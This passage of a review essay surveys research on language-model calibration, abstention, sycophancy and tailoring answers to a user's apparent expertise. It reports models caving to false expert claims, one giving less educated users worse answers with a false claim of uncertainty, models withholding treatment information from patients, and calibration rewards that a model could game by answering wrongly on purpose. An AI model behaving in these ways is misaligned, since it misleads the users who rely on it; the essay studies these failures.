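The models abstained more when the rules stated a higher threshold, but still not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at 0.75 means that a model was right on less than 75% of the questions it answered.

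The experiment shows that the scoring rule can change which model looks better. It doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from benchmarks, because nobody retrained a model under the new rule. Choosing *t* is also a problem, since users rarely mention how serious a mistake would be.

Relative expertise offers one way to think about that choice. Kalai and colleagues point out that penalising errors is equivalent to giving a fraction *t* of a point for abstaining. If abstaining leaves users to rely on their own judgement, *t* should equal their chance of being right. If the homeowner judges 60% of load-bearing walls correctly, the builder judges 95% correctly, and both would follow whatever the chatbot told them, then the chatbot should answer the homeowner whenever it is more than 60% sure, but the builder only when it is more than 95% sure. No single threshold suits both, but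 if the chatbot stated its confidence accurately, each could apply their own.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues trained a model to give such statements. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing for the reason that Kalai and colleagues describe. Damani and colleagues had the model give a confidence between 0 and 1 along with each answer, and changed the reward to

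reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 1 − 0.16, or 0.84, if it is right, and loses 0.36 if it is wrong. An answer with a stated confidence of 1 earns 1 or loses 1.

To see why this encourages accurate confidence, fix the answer, let *p* be its true probability of being right, and let *s* be the stated confidence. The average reward is

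*p*[1 − (1 − *s*)²] − (1 − *p*)*s*² = 2*ps* − *s*² = *p*² − (*s* − *p*)²

The stated confidence *s* affects only the last term, which is zero when *s* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 0.6, 0.27 for stating 0.9, and 0.20 for stating 1. Understating confidence lowers the reward as much as overstating it by the same amount, so stating 0.3 also gives 0.27. When *s* equals *p*, the average reward is *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

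Some rewards for calibration lack this second property. If the reward were only the squared penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving obviously wrong answers with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that models could exploit earlier methods in this way because those methods rewarded calibration alone.

Adding a point for correctness doesn't always stop a model from being wrong on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way of scoring probabilities, an absurd answer with a confidence of 0 would still earn 0. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model would score better by being wrong on purpose unless it had an answer more than about 65% likely to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the logarithmic penalty having no upper limit, while the Brier penalty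 can never exceed 1.

This reward doesn't train a model to abstain. Since *p*² is never negative, even a wild guess loses no reward on average if the model gives it a suitably low confidence. The benefit to users therefore depends on whether the product shows them that confidence.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, now outdated open-weight model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

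| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the ordinary reward left the model's stated confidence no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, as measured by AUC. The ECE figures are what one would expect from a model that always claimed to be 100% sure (1 − 0.63 = 0.37 and 1 − 0.539 ≈ 0.46). This is more direct evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument than their own experiment, because this experiment changed the reward itself.

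The calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with hardly any loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones transferred better, with an AUC of nearly 0.7 on both kinds of question. On unfamiliar questions, users could therefore put some trust in how the model ranked its answers by confidence, but not in the percentages it gave.

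Training on mathematics produced a similar pattern. Compared with the ordinary reward, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. Teaching the model from examples of how to reason about uncertainty before this training improved calibration further, but lowered accuracy on other subjects from about 51% to 44%.

The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, so Damani and colleagues tested whether the analysis or the reward had improved its calibration. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, and telling the model trained with the reward to skip its analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

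Even after this training, when the researchers sampled many answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. A user who asked twice could get two incompatible answers, both with high confidence.

### Words instead of numbers

Confidence stated as a number can sound unnatural, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. Hedges sound more natural, but Tao and colleagues' results suggest that they carry different information from numbers. On NQ-Open, when the prompt told GPT-5-mini to hedge, its hedges were better calibrated than its numbers (an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.32) but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.74). This is probably because the hedged answers sounded less sure overall, which reduced overconfidence without identifying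 which answers were doubtful.

Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to hedge, and both its calibration and its discrimination improved. They scored hedges using people's ratings, so the training targeted the confidence a reader would infer. But the raters judged English sentences, and Rathi and colleagues' results from Japanese suggest that the same scores wouldn't suit every language.

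### Confidence before and after a task

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study by Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University that tested whether chatbots, like people, can revise their opinion of their own ability after trying a task. People and four language models estimated how well they would do at answering trivia questions, predicting American football results and Oscar winners, or identifying sketches. Afterwards, they estimated how well they had done.

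Both people and models were overconfident before the task. Afterward, people's estimates moved closer to their real scores, while the models, if anything, became more overconfident. In the most extreme case, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

The researchers collected data over two years from successive versions of each model, so the problem wasn't limited to one release. But all of those versions are now out of date, and Gemini's result on the sketches was far from typical. When the answer matters, Cash suggests asking a chatbot how confident it is, because low confidence is a good reason to distrust the answer. High confidence from such models is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

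### How well calibrated are recent models?

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison. It gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option multiple-choice questions and asked them to answer each one and state how likely that answer was to be right. The questions covered mathematics, spatial puzzles, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

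| Model or person | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guessing with 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

The human figure comes from one person, who had internet access and a minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general. Still, it suggests that the best models were no longer severely overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

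Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than random guessing with 25% confidence, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat as a sign of poor calibration. But the Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are for the model and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that got 60% of the questions right and gave 60% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would score 0.24, worse than the 0.1875 for random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was certainly miscalibrated, because it scored above 0.25, the worst score a perfectly calibrated model can get.

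Flash-Lite was also one of the newest models in the test, so newer models aren't necessarily well calibrated. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same family and generation. People who use a cheaper version of a chatbot may therefore get less reliable statements of confidence as well as less accurate answers.

The available figures for newer models mostly concern abstention. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first among the models tested for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, but only 15th on a measure of how often a model admits ignorance or declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

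Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model guessed more and abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when answering factual questions from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Whether that leaves users worse off depends on how much errors harm them. Suppose a new version gives five more right answers and five more wrong ones per 100 questions. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two versions are equally useful. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, as at Kalai and colleagues' threshold of 0.9, the new version scores 40 points lower.

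Tests that use factual questions also miss other kinds of misplaced confidence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. Anthropic found the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. Originality has no answer key, so a reward like Damani and colleagues' would be hard to apply.

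### Does hedging make a model less useful?

A model trained to admit uncertainty may give fewer useful answers if it does so by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy by seven percentage points, and a user who could easily have checked the answers would have lost some correct ones.

That objection is weaker against stated confidence, because the model still gives its answer. Damani and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence with almost no loss of accuracy. When they sampled several answers to a question and gave more weight to the confident ones, the combined answer was more accurate than a simple majority vote.

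Too much hedging would make a model less useful, but a calibration reward also discourages it. A model that gave 60% confidence to answers that were always right would lose 0.16 points on each. A model can also be cautious in more helpful ways than adding "I'm not sure". Kalai and colleagues mention leaving out doubtful details and asking questions. If the user asks for a date, "sometime in autumn" may be enough.

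A calibrated model will hedge less often as it becomes more accurate, but greater accuracy won't make the problem disappear. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, some questions have no answer that a model could find, however capable it is.

It is less clear whether people like a model that hedges. Tao and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy. In one, the medical search experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges made people more accurate but less likely to agree with the system. This result supports the claim about accuracy better than the one about trust.

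Preference training could undo the benefits of a calibration reward if people give higher ratings to answers that sound sure. Raters who know the correct answer can mark down a confident mistake, but users who know less than the model often can't. A company could test whether users come to value calibration by randomly giving some of them a calibrated model for several weeks, letting users learn which answers were wrong, and comparing how many in each group kept using their model.

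## Models that adjust to the user's apparent expertise

A chatbot that states its confidence accurately might give a diagnosis with 60% confidence. If the user replies, "I'm a cardiologist, and that's wrong", the model has to determine how far to revise its answer, as people do when they take advice from someone who may know more. It usually has only the user's words as evidence of their expertise. What a user writes can also affect the model's first answer and what it discloses about its limits.

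### When a model should give way

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user at the expense of accuracy, but changing an answer can sometimes make the model more accurate. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model is 60% likely to be right while the user, a real cardiologist, is 90% likely to be right. If their errors are independent, the cardiologist is right in 86% of their disagreements, so the model should switch to the cardiologist's answer. If the model were 95% likely to be right, it should keep its own answer.

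A typed claim to be a cardiologist is weaker evidence than a verified one. Suppose cardiologists answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and only half the people who claim to be cardiologists are telling the truth. If the other half are right 50% of the time, people who make the claim are right 70% of the time on average. When such a user disagrees with a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the model should switch to the user's answer. A model that is 75% sure should switch only if the user is a verified cardiologist.

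*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also uses Bayes' rule, the formula behind these calculations, to judge when a model should change its answer. It notes that the model's initial confidence and the source's reliability are usually unknown in real conversations. It reports that reducing sycophancy without deciding how much weight each source deserves makes models less responsive to context in general, so a model trained never to change its answer when challenged would also ignore the real cardiologist.

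### Separating agreement from uncertainty

The rate at which a model changes its answers mixes two things, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out: how much a suggestion influences the model, and how firmly it held its answer to begin with. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate them. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions with ten options, asked each question 100 times (50 times for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since replaced), and calculated the entropy of the answers:

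*H* = −(sum over all options of *p* × log₂ *p*)

Here *p* is the share of times the model chose an option. *H* is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time and 1 if it splits evenly between two answers.

The model then answered a version of the question with only four options, one of them right. The researchers then offered it a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked it to choose between that and its first answer. They call switching when *H* is 0 "pure sycophancy" and switching when *H* is above 0 "uncertainty-driven conformity".

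| Subject | Average switching, *H* = 0 | Average switching, *H* > 0 | GPT-5.4, *H* = 0 | GPT-5.4, *H* > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Models switched answers more often when their earlier answers had varied, which supports the idea that uncertainty causes some of the switching. But "pure sycophancy" is a questionable name for the rest, because these figures come from a neutral prompt that told the model to consider an alternative and contained no opinion for it to agree with.

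Some of the models may also have been unsure of the answers they gave up. If a model always chose the same wrong option out of ten, that option would be missing from the random set of four two-thirds of the time. The model would then have to start with an answer it wouldn't normally choose, and in one case out of nine the new suggestion would be its usual answer. This could help explain why models with *H* = 0 switched so often on the medical questions, if they often had a consistent wrong answer.

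### Doctors and economists

Guo and colleagues then varied who made the suggestion while keeping the question and the wrong option the same. The neutral prompt presented the option for consideration, the assertive one used "I believe" to present it as correct, and the authoritative one attributed it to the attending physician or a panel of senior economists.

Models generally switched answers more often as the authority increased. On the economics questions, authority made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B more likely to switch even when their answers had never varied. It barely changed how often GPT-5.4 switched at zero uncertainty, but made its switching rise more steeply as uncertainty increased. Olmo 3.1 32B showed both effects. GPT-5.4's pattern is the easiest to defend, since a model has more reason to listen to an expert when it is unsure.

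However, the authority in these prompts was a third party whom the user quoted. Claims about the user's own expertise may matter much less. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,600 factual questions, with a right or wrong suggestion worded in 21 ways. Without a suggestion, the models averaged 57% accuracy. A wrong answer attributed to "an expert in this area" lowered this by 16 percentage points, and one that began "We think" lowered it by 29. Whether users called themselves experts in the subject, experts in something else, or non-experts made a difference of at most two points. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) similarly found that describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed each model's agreement with wrong opinions by no more than 4.4%.

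Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found a larger effect in medicine. They tested five open-weight models on 500 questions, in 1.2 million trials. A simulated user made a false claim either with the question or after the model had answered correctly. The table shows how often the models accepted the claim.

| User's claimed role | Claim made with the question | Claim made after a correct answer |
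|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Nurse | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Medical student | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| Physician | 2.9% | 9.0% |

These results conflict with Seo and colleagues' less than they seem to. Seo and colleagues always gave the suggestion with the question, and here too, in that condition, the gap between physicians and laypeople was under one percentage point. Claimed expertise mattered more when the user challenged an answer the model had already given.

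The models deferred far more to medical students than to nurses, which is not a very sensible ranking of the roles. Deference also varied greatly between models. After a challenge, a DeepSeek model accepted 20.8% of false claims from physicians and 9.8% from laypeople, while gpt-oss-120b accepted no more than 0.5% from any role.

Because every claim was false, the experiment can't show whether models defer to physicians too much overall. Real physicians are right more often than laypeople, so a model that never gave them more weight would sometimes reject good corrections. But in half the trials, the model's instructions contained the verified answer, and models that had answered correctly still gave way in 6.3% of those trials, which is hard to justify whoever the user claims to be.

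A fairer test would make experts' suggestions correct more often than novices' and check whether the model's shifts match that difference in accuracy. *BASIL* (2025) comes closer to this by comparing models' shifts with Bayesian updating instead of counting every shift as an error. It found that sycophancy significantly increased errors in most of the models that were already shifting too far.

### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

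Clues about a user's expertise can also affect a model's first answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three now-outdated models by putting short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. In their main experiment, all three did worse on questions about common misconceptions when the user had little education or wrote imperfect English.

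The biographies were caricatures, though. One less educated user was Alexei, who fished, mended old cars and wrote in broken English. A further experiment isolated education better by comparing biographies with the same hobbies and similar language. It gave these results on school science questions:

| User described | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
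| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude did much worse for the less educated Iranian, but GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama did worse with any biography, and worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. The cleanest comparison therefore shows a serious problem in one model, not a general tendency for models to give less educated users worse answers.

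Claude also declined to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It told one user that it couldn't give a confident answer "based on the background you shared", although it answered the same question correctly for other users. This admission of uncertainty was false, though it looked honest. Some of Claude's other replies imitated the user's broken English, so it may have treated the biography partly as a character to play.

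Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, come closest to repeating the study on newer models. They described the person asking and told the models to answer objectively. On biomedical questions, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 41% of the time for advanced readers and 31% for beginning readers, while the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52% and 51%. On graduate-level science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about five percentage points lower for beginning readers. Describing the person as having less authority on the subject, such as a school student preparing a science project, did not consistently lower accuracy.

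Irrelevant descriptions of the user caused false admissions of ignorance here too. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which adding an unrelated description had changed whether the answer was right, and in 868 of them the model's output was a claim not to know. In one case, the response to a user described as a retired Salvation Army colleague was that the model lacked the expertise to answer a question about Parkinson's disease. The same model had answered that question correctly without a description.

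The instruction to be objective helped. On one set of short factual questions, it reduced the drop in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy caused by unrelated descriptions from 22% of its normal level to 0.3%. Even with the instruction, its accuracy on those questions fell from 32% to about 15% when the user was either very credulous or very sceptical. All of these models are now out of date, and there seems to be no direct repeat of the 2024 experiment on models released in 2026.

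### What models tell experts and novices about their limits

The best evidence on current models comes from mental health. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to 19 cases, each written in three versions, as if the question came from a clinician treating the patient, from a caregiver close to the patient, or from the patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to caregivers and patients. They included a disclaimer, such as that they were not a doctor, in 6% of answers to clinicians and 14% of answers to caregivers and patients.

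| Model | Advised clinicians to consult a professional | Advised patients to do so | Gave clinicians a disclaimer | Gave patients a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 43% | 99% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54% | 93% | 0% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 99% | 0% | 28% |
| Grok 4.6 | 77% | 100% | 7% | 40% |

It makes sense to tell clinicians less often to see a professional, since they are professionals themselves, but the models also changed their recommendations. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models recommended the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to caregivers and 18% of answers to patients. When asked specifically about medication, they recommended it in 91%, 83% and 79% of answers. Patients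 could therefore usually find out about the drug, but only if they thought to ask about medication.

The clinician's version of each case always named the condition, while most of the patients' versions only described symptoms. Caution is reasonable when the diagnosis is unclear, because the drug can be risky for people with bulimia or anorexia, which may sound similar. But the unclear diagnosis probably doesn't fully explain why the models answered patients and clinicians differently. Flathers and colleagues also had 29 of the models rate treatments for the same cases from −3 to +3. The 20 that never volunteered the drug to patients still rated it +2.2 on average for the patients' cases, slightly higher than the +2.0 they gave it for the clinicians' cases.

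This evidence doesn't show whether models express their uncertainty more accurately to experts or to novices. Disclaimers and advice to see a doctor don't indicate how likely an answer is to be wrong. Comparing the two groups would require questions with known answers, the same facts in every version of a question, and a measure of how well the model's hedges separate its right answers from its wrong ones for each kind of user. Researchers have measured very little of this so far.

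### Changing the explanation without changing the facts

Chatbots have good reason to adapt the form of a disclosure to the user's expertise. For example, a chatbot that is 80% sure a wall isn't load-bearing could give both a builder and a homeowner that probability, and tell them its answer assumes the joists run parallel to the wall. The homeowner may also need to know what a joist is, why its direction matters, and that 80% isn't sure enough to start removing the wall. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that estimates expertise from the wording of a question and the user's typing patterns, and adapts detail, terminology and complexity accordingly.

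Adapting the substance is harder to justify. As Akpinar and colleagues argue, the correct answer to a factual question doesn't depend on who asks it. A model may have good reason to be more confident when a specialist describes a case more completely, but the reason should be the extra details, not the specialist's title. A user's ability doesn't justify changing the stated confidence either, since the builder and the homeowner can each decide whether the same figure is high enough to act on.

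Models are also poor at estimating expertise. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) found that models' judgements of how much a user knew about a question often changed from one run to the next, and noted that anybody can paste in a question full of jargon. A novice who does this may not get a warning they need, and is less likely than an expert to notice that it is missing. An expert who types carelessly may get a vaguer answer.

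One objection is that some information is more dangerous to novices. In Flathers and colleagues' audit, 70 of 240 mentions of lisdexamfetamine to clinicians included a dose, compared with 4 of 265 to patients and caregivers. Leaving out the dose seems sensible when a doctor has to prescribe the drug anyway, but if the model leaves out the drug itself, a patient who has never heard of it can't ask a doctor about it. Flathers and colleagues consider giving clinicians the information and everyone else a referral, but they warn that inferring from the text who is asking is easy to game and could treat some groups unfairly. They favour cautious information for everybody, with frequent audits.

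Guo and colleagues suggest that an assistant for physicians should be open to correction, while a tool for patients should hold firm. This is more practical than judging each user's claims of expertise, because a hospital can check who has access to its system. But patients have information about their own symptoms that the model lacks. A patient tool should resist an unsupported claim that two drugs are safe together, but still change its answer when a patient mentions that a headache came on suddenly.

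## AI advisers that sometimes give no advice

An AI adviser can withhold advice when its answer is likely to be wrong or the user probably doesn't need help. Developers can train models to do this, but withholding some advice may change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether this effect depends on how expert people think they are.

### A test with financial decisions

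The researchers ran a pilot with 113 people, then registered their plan and recruited 600 people in the United States. They analysed data from the 455 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Participants first rated from 1 to 5 how well three statements described them, such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment". The 115 people who averaged 4 or more counted as experts. The paper calls them the top 30%, although they make up a quarter of the sample.

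Each participant then made eight decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Every question had two good options, such as a low-fee stock index fund for the investment question, and the rest were clearly worse, such as a single technology company's stock. Participants chose an option, saw a message from an AI adviser, and could then change their choice. They never learned which options were good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the advice beforehand, and all of it was sound.

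| Decisions | Adviser that always advised (213 people) | Adviser that sometimes abstained (242 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Confirmed good choices and corrected poor ones | Same |
| 3–6 | Same, except on two random decisions, where it recommended a good option the person hadn't chosen | Same, except on two random decisions, where it displayed "No advice available" |
| 7–8 | Recommended a good option the person hadn't chosen | Same |

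The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions as how often people switched to the recommended option. People in the second group had read that the AI would advise them only when its input would be highly valuable. In fact, a computer picked the abstentions at random, which let the researchers study reactions to abstention without also changing the quality of the advice.

### Opposite reactions

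| | Acceptance, always advised | Acceptance, sometimes abstained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |
| All participants | 64% | 64% | 0 |

The main model adjusts for differences such as people's initial confidence and whether their first choice was good. In that model, the effect of abstention on acceptance was about 19 percentage points more positive for self-rated experts than for everyone else (an interaction of 1.047 in log-odds, *p* = .016).

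The evidence that the two groups reacted differently is stronger than the evidence that either group changed. The fall among non-experts was not statistically significant. The experts' rise also fell slightly short of significance, with an unadjusted *p* of about .07 calculated from the published standard errors.

The result also depends somewhat on who counts as an expert. If the cutoff drops by one step, so that 174 people qualify, the interaction shrinks to 0.625 and is no longer significant. It grows with stricter cutoffs, but the strictest leaves only 30 experts. The interaction was significant (*p* = .032) in an analysis that used the whole scale instead of a cutoff.

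People rated their own expertise rather than being randomly assigned to a group, so another difference between the groups, such as interest in finance, could explain the pattern. Actual skill doesn't seem to explain it, because people's accuracy on the early questions did not predict how they reacted to abstention, although six questions at most give only a rough measure of skill. The self-rated experts also weren't much better at the task. On the last two decisions, about 68% of their first choices were good, compared with about 60% for everyone else.

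### Cognitive burden

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' reaction to cognitive burden, the mental effort of understanding advice and deciding whether to rely on it. A person who already has a firm view has to reconcile it with every recommendation, so fewer recommendations mean less work. Someone who finds the question itself hard doesn't get this relief when the AI gives no advice.

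After the last decision, participants rated three statements about burden, such as "It was difficult to assess when to rely on the AI". On a five-point scale, self-rated experts averaged 2.64 when the AI always advised and 2.14 when it sometimes abstained. Everyone else averaged 2.81 in both cases. The difference between the groups was significant (*p* = .024).

The researchers then estimated how much of the rise in acceptance came through burden by combining the effect of abstention on burden with the link between burden and acceptance. For self-rated experts, the estimate was 2.3 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 6.2), about a seventh of the 15-point rise.

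The paper nevertheless concludes that burden explains the difference between the groups, partly because abstention had almost no remaining direct effect in this model. But the model assumed that the direct effect was the same for experts and non-experts. If abstention had a positive direct effect in one group and a smaller negative one in a group three times the size, the average would be close to zero, however much burden mattered. People also rated the burden after deciding whether to accept the advice, and those who had resisted it may have remembered it as harder work.

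Another possible explanation is that experts dislike needless suggestions, but a check by Wolczynski and colleagues did not support it. Among experts who always got advice, those who were contradicted more often accepted no less advice later. When the AI always advised, it contradicted people about three times in the first six decisions, compared with once when it sometimes abstained. In most of the extra contradictions, the AI advised people who had chosen well to pick something else.

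This check can't settle the question, because everyone in that group got two of the extra recommendations. They differed only in how often they had chosen badly on the other questions and received a correction. To separate the two explanations, the experiment needed a third adviser that confirmed good choices and corrected poor ones throughout.

### Experts' acceptance over time

Wolczynski and colleagues also compared how experts behaved before and after the AI first abstained or, in the other group, first gave an extra recommendation. They used only the questions where the expert's first choice was poor.

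| Self-rated experts who first chose badly | Acceptance before | Acceptance after |
|---|---|---|
| AI always advised | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| AI sometimes abstained | 60.6% | 67.2% |

They conclude that abstention kept experts' willingness to take advice from falling but did not raise it. The pattern resembles the one among hospital radiologists who stopped using AI results, although here it appeared within 15 minutes. The gap afterwards was significant (*p* = .013), but the fall among experts who always got advice was not (*p* = .082). The analysis uses only 182 answers.

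The similar rates beforehand are also evidence against the idea that experts simply believed the favourable description of the selective adviser. But there were so few answers that the comparison could have missed a sizeable early difference, and the researchers acknowledge that the description may have mattered once people saw the AI abstain.

### Did people make better decisions?

Higher acceptance didn't always mean a better decision. On the last two questions, 62% of first choices were already good, and people who accepted the advice after a good first choice swapped one good option for another. The experts' increase in acceptance looked larger when their first choice was poor, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

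In an exploratory analysis, the AI's abstention improved the accuracy of final answers on the last two questions more for experts than for non-experts (*p* = .036). But the paper's descriptive statistics also show that people lost accuracy on the earlier questions, where the AI withheld good advice.

| Share of final choices that were good | Experts, always advised | Experts, sometimes abstained | Others, always advised | Others, sometimes abstained |
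|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions 3–6 | 85% | 82% | 93% | 84% |
| Decisions 7–8 | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |
| Average number of good choices out of six | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.1 |

Over all six decisions, experts made about as many good choices with abstention as without it, while non-experts made nearly half a good choice fewer on average. Abstention could still help experts, because a real system would try to withhold its bad advice, whereas this one withheld good advice at random. But if a system's advice is often wrong, getting experts to accept more of it could do harm.

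### How people react to refusals

People generally dislike it when a chatbot refuses to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans rate 18 responses to general questions, some correct and some false. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 were refusals.

Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals. They rated unexplained refusals about 1.2 on a five-point scale. When the AI gave a short reason, such as having found conflicting information, the rating rose to 1.9 if it refused twice, but only to 1.4 if it refused four times, which was not a significant improvement.

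Nahar and colleagues point out that people preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. But the accuracy ratings differed by only about 0.8 points, so many participants probably didn't realise the false answers were false. Even so, training a model on ratings like these would reward guessing.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that declining to answer some questions makes an AI's other answers seem more reliable. Participants rated those answers as equally accurate however often the AI refused. Wolczynski and colleagues likewise found that abstention did not significantly raise experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations, although the study's instructions had described them as high-confidence.

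Refusals did not lower people's overall rating of the AI on average. But people with a strong need for closure, who dislike uncertainty and want definite answers, rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so they may be the most at risk from wrong answers. Need for closure isn't the same as low perceived expertise, and Nahar and colleagues did not test whether self-rated experts reacted differently.

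The wording of a refusal also affects how people react. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites an experiment by Wester and colleagues in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested responses to possibly harmful requests with 480 participants and found that giving general information without risky details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People may resent a safety refusal for reasons that don't apply when an AI lacks an answer, but "No advice available" is still a very brief denial. The non-experts might have responded better to a message that explained why there was no advice or suggested where to look.

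### When users misread silence

Abstention can also mislead people about the question they are answering. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination. An AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For half the clinicians, it withheld the predictions that the researchers knew were wrong, plus a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

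| On the conditions the AI withheld | Clinicians alone | With the AI's mostly wrong predictions | With "the model defers to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

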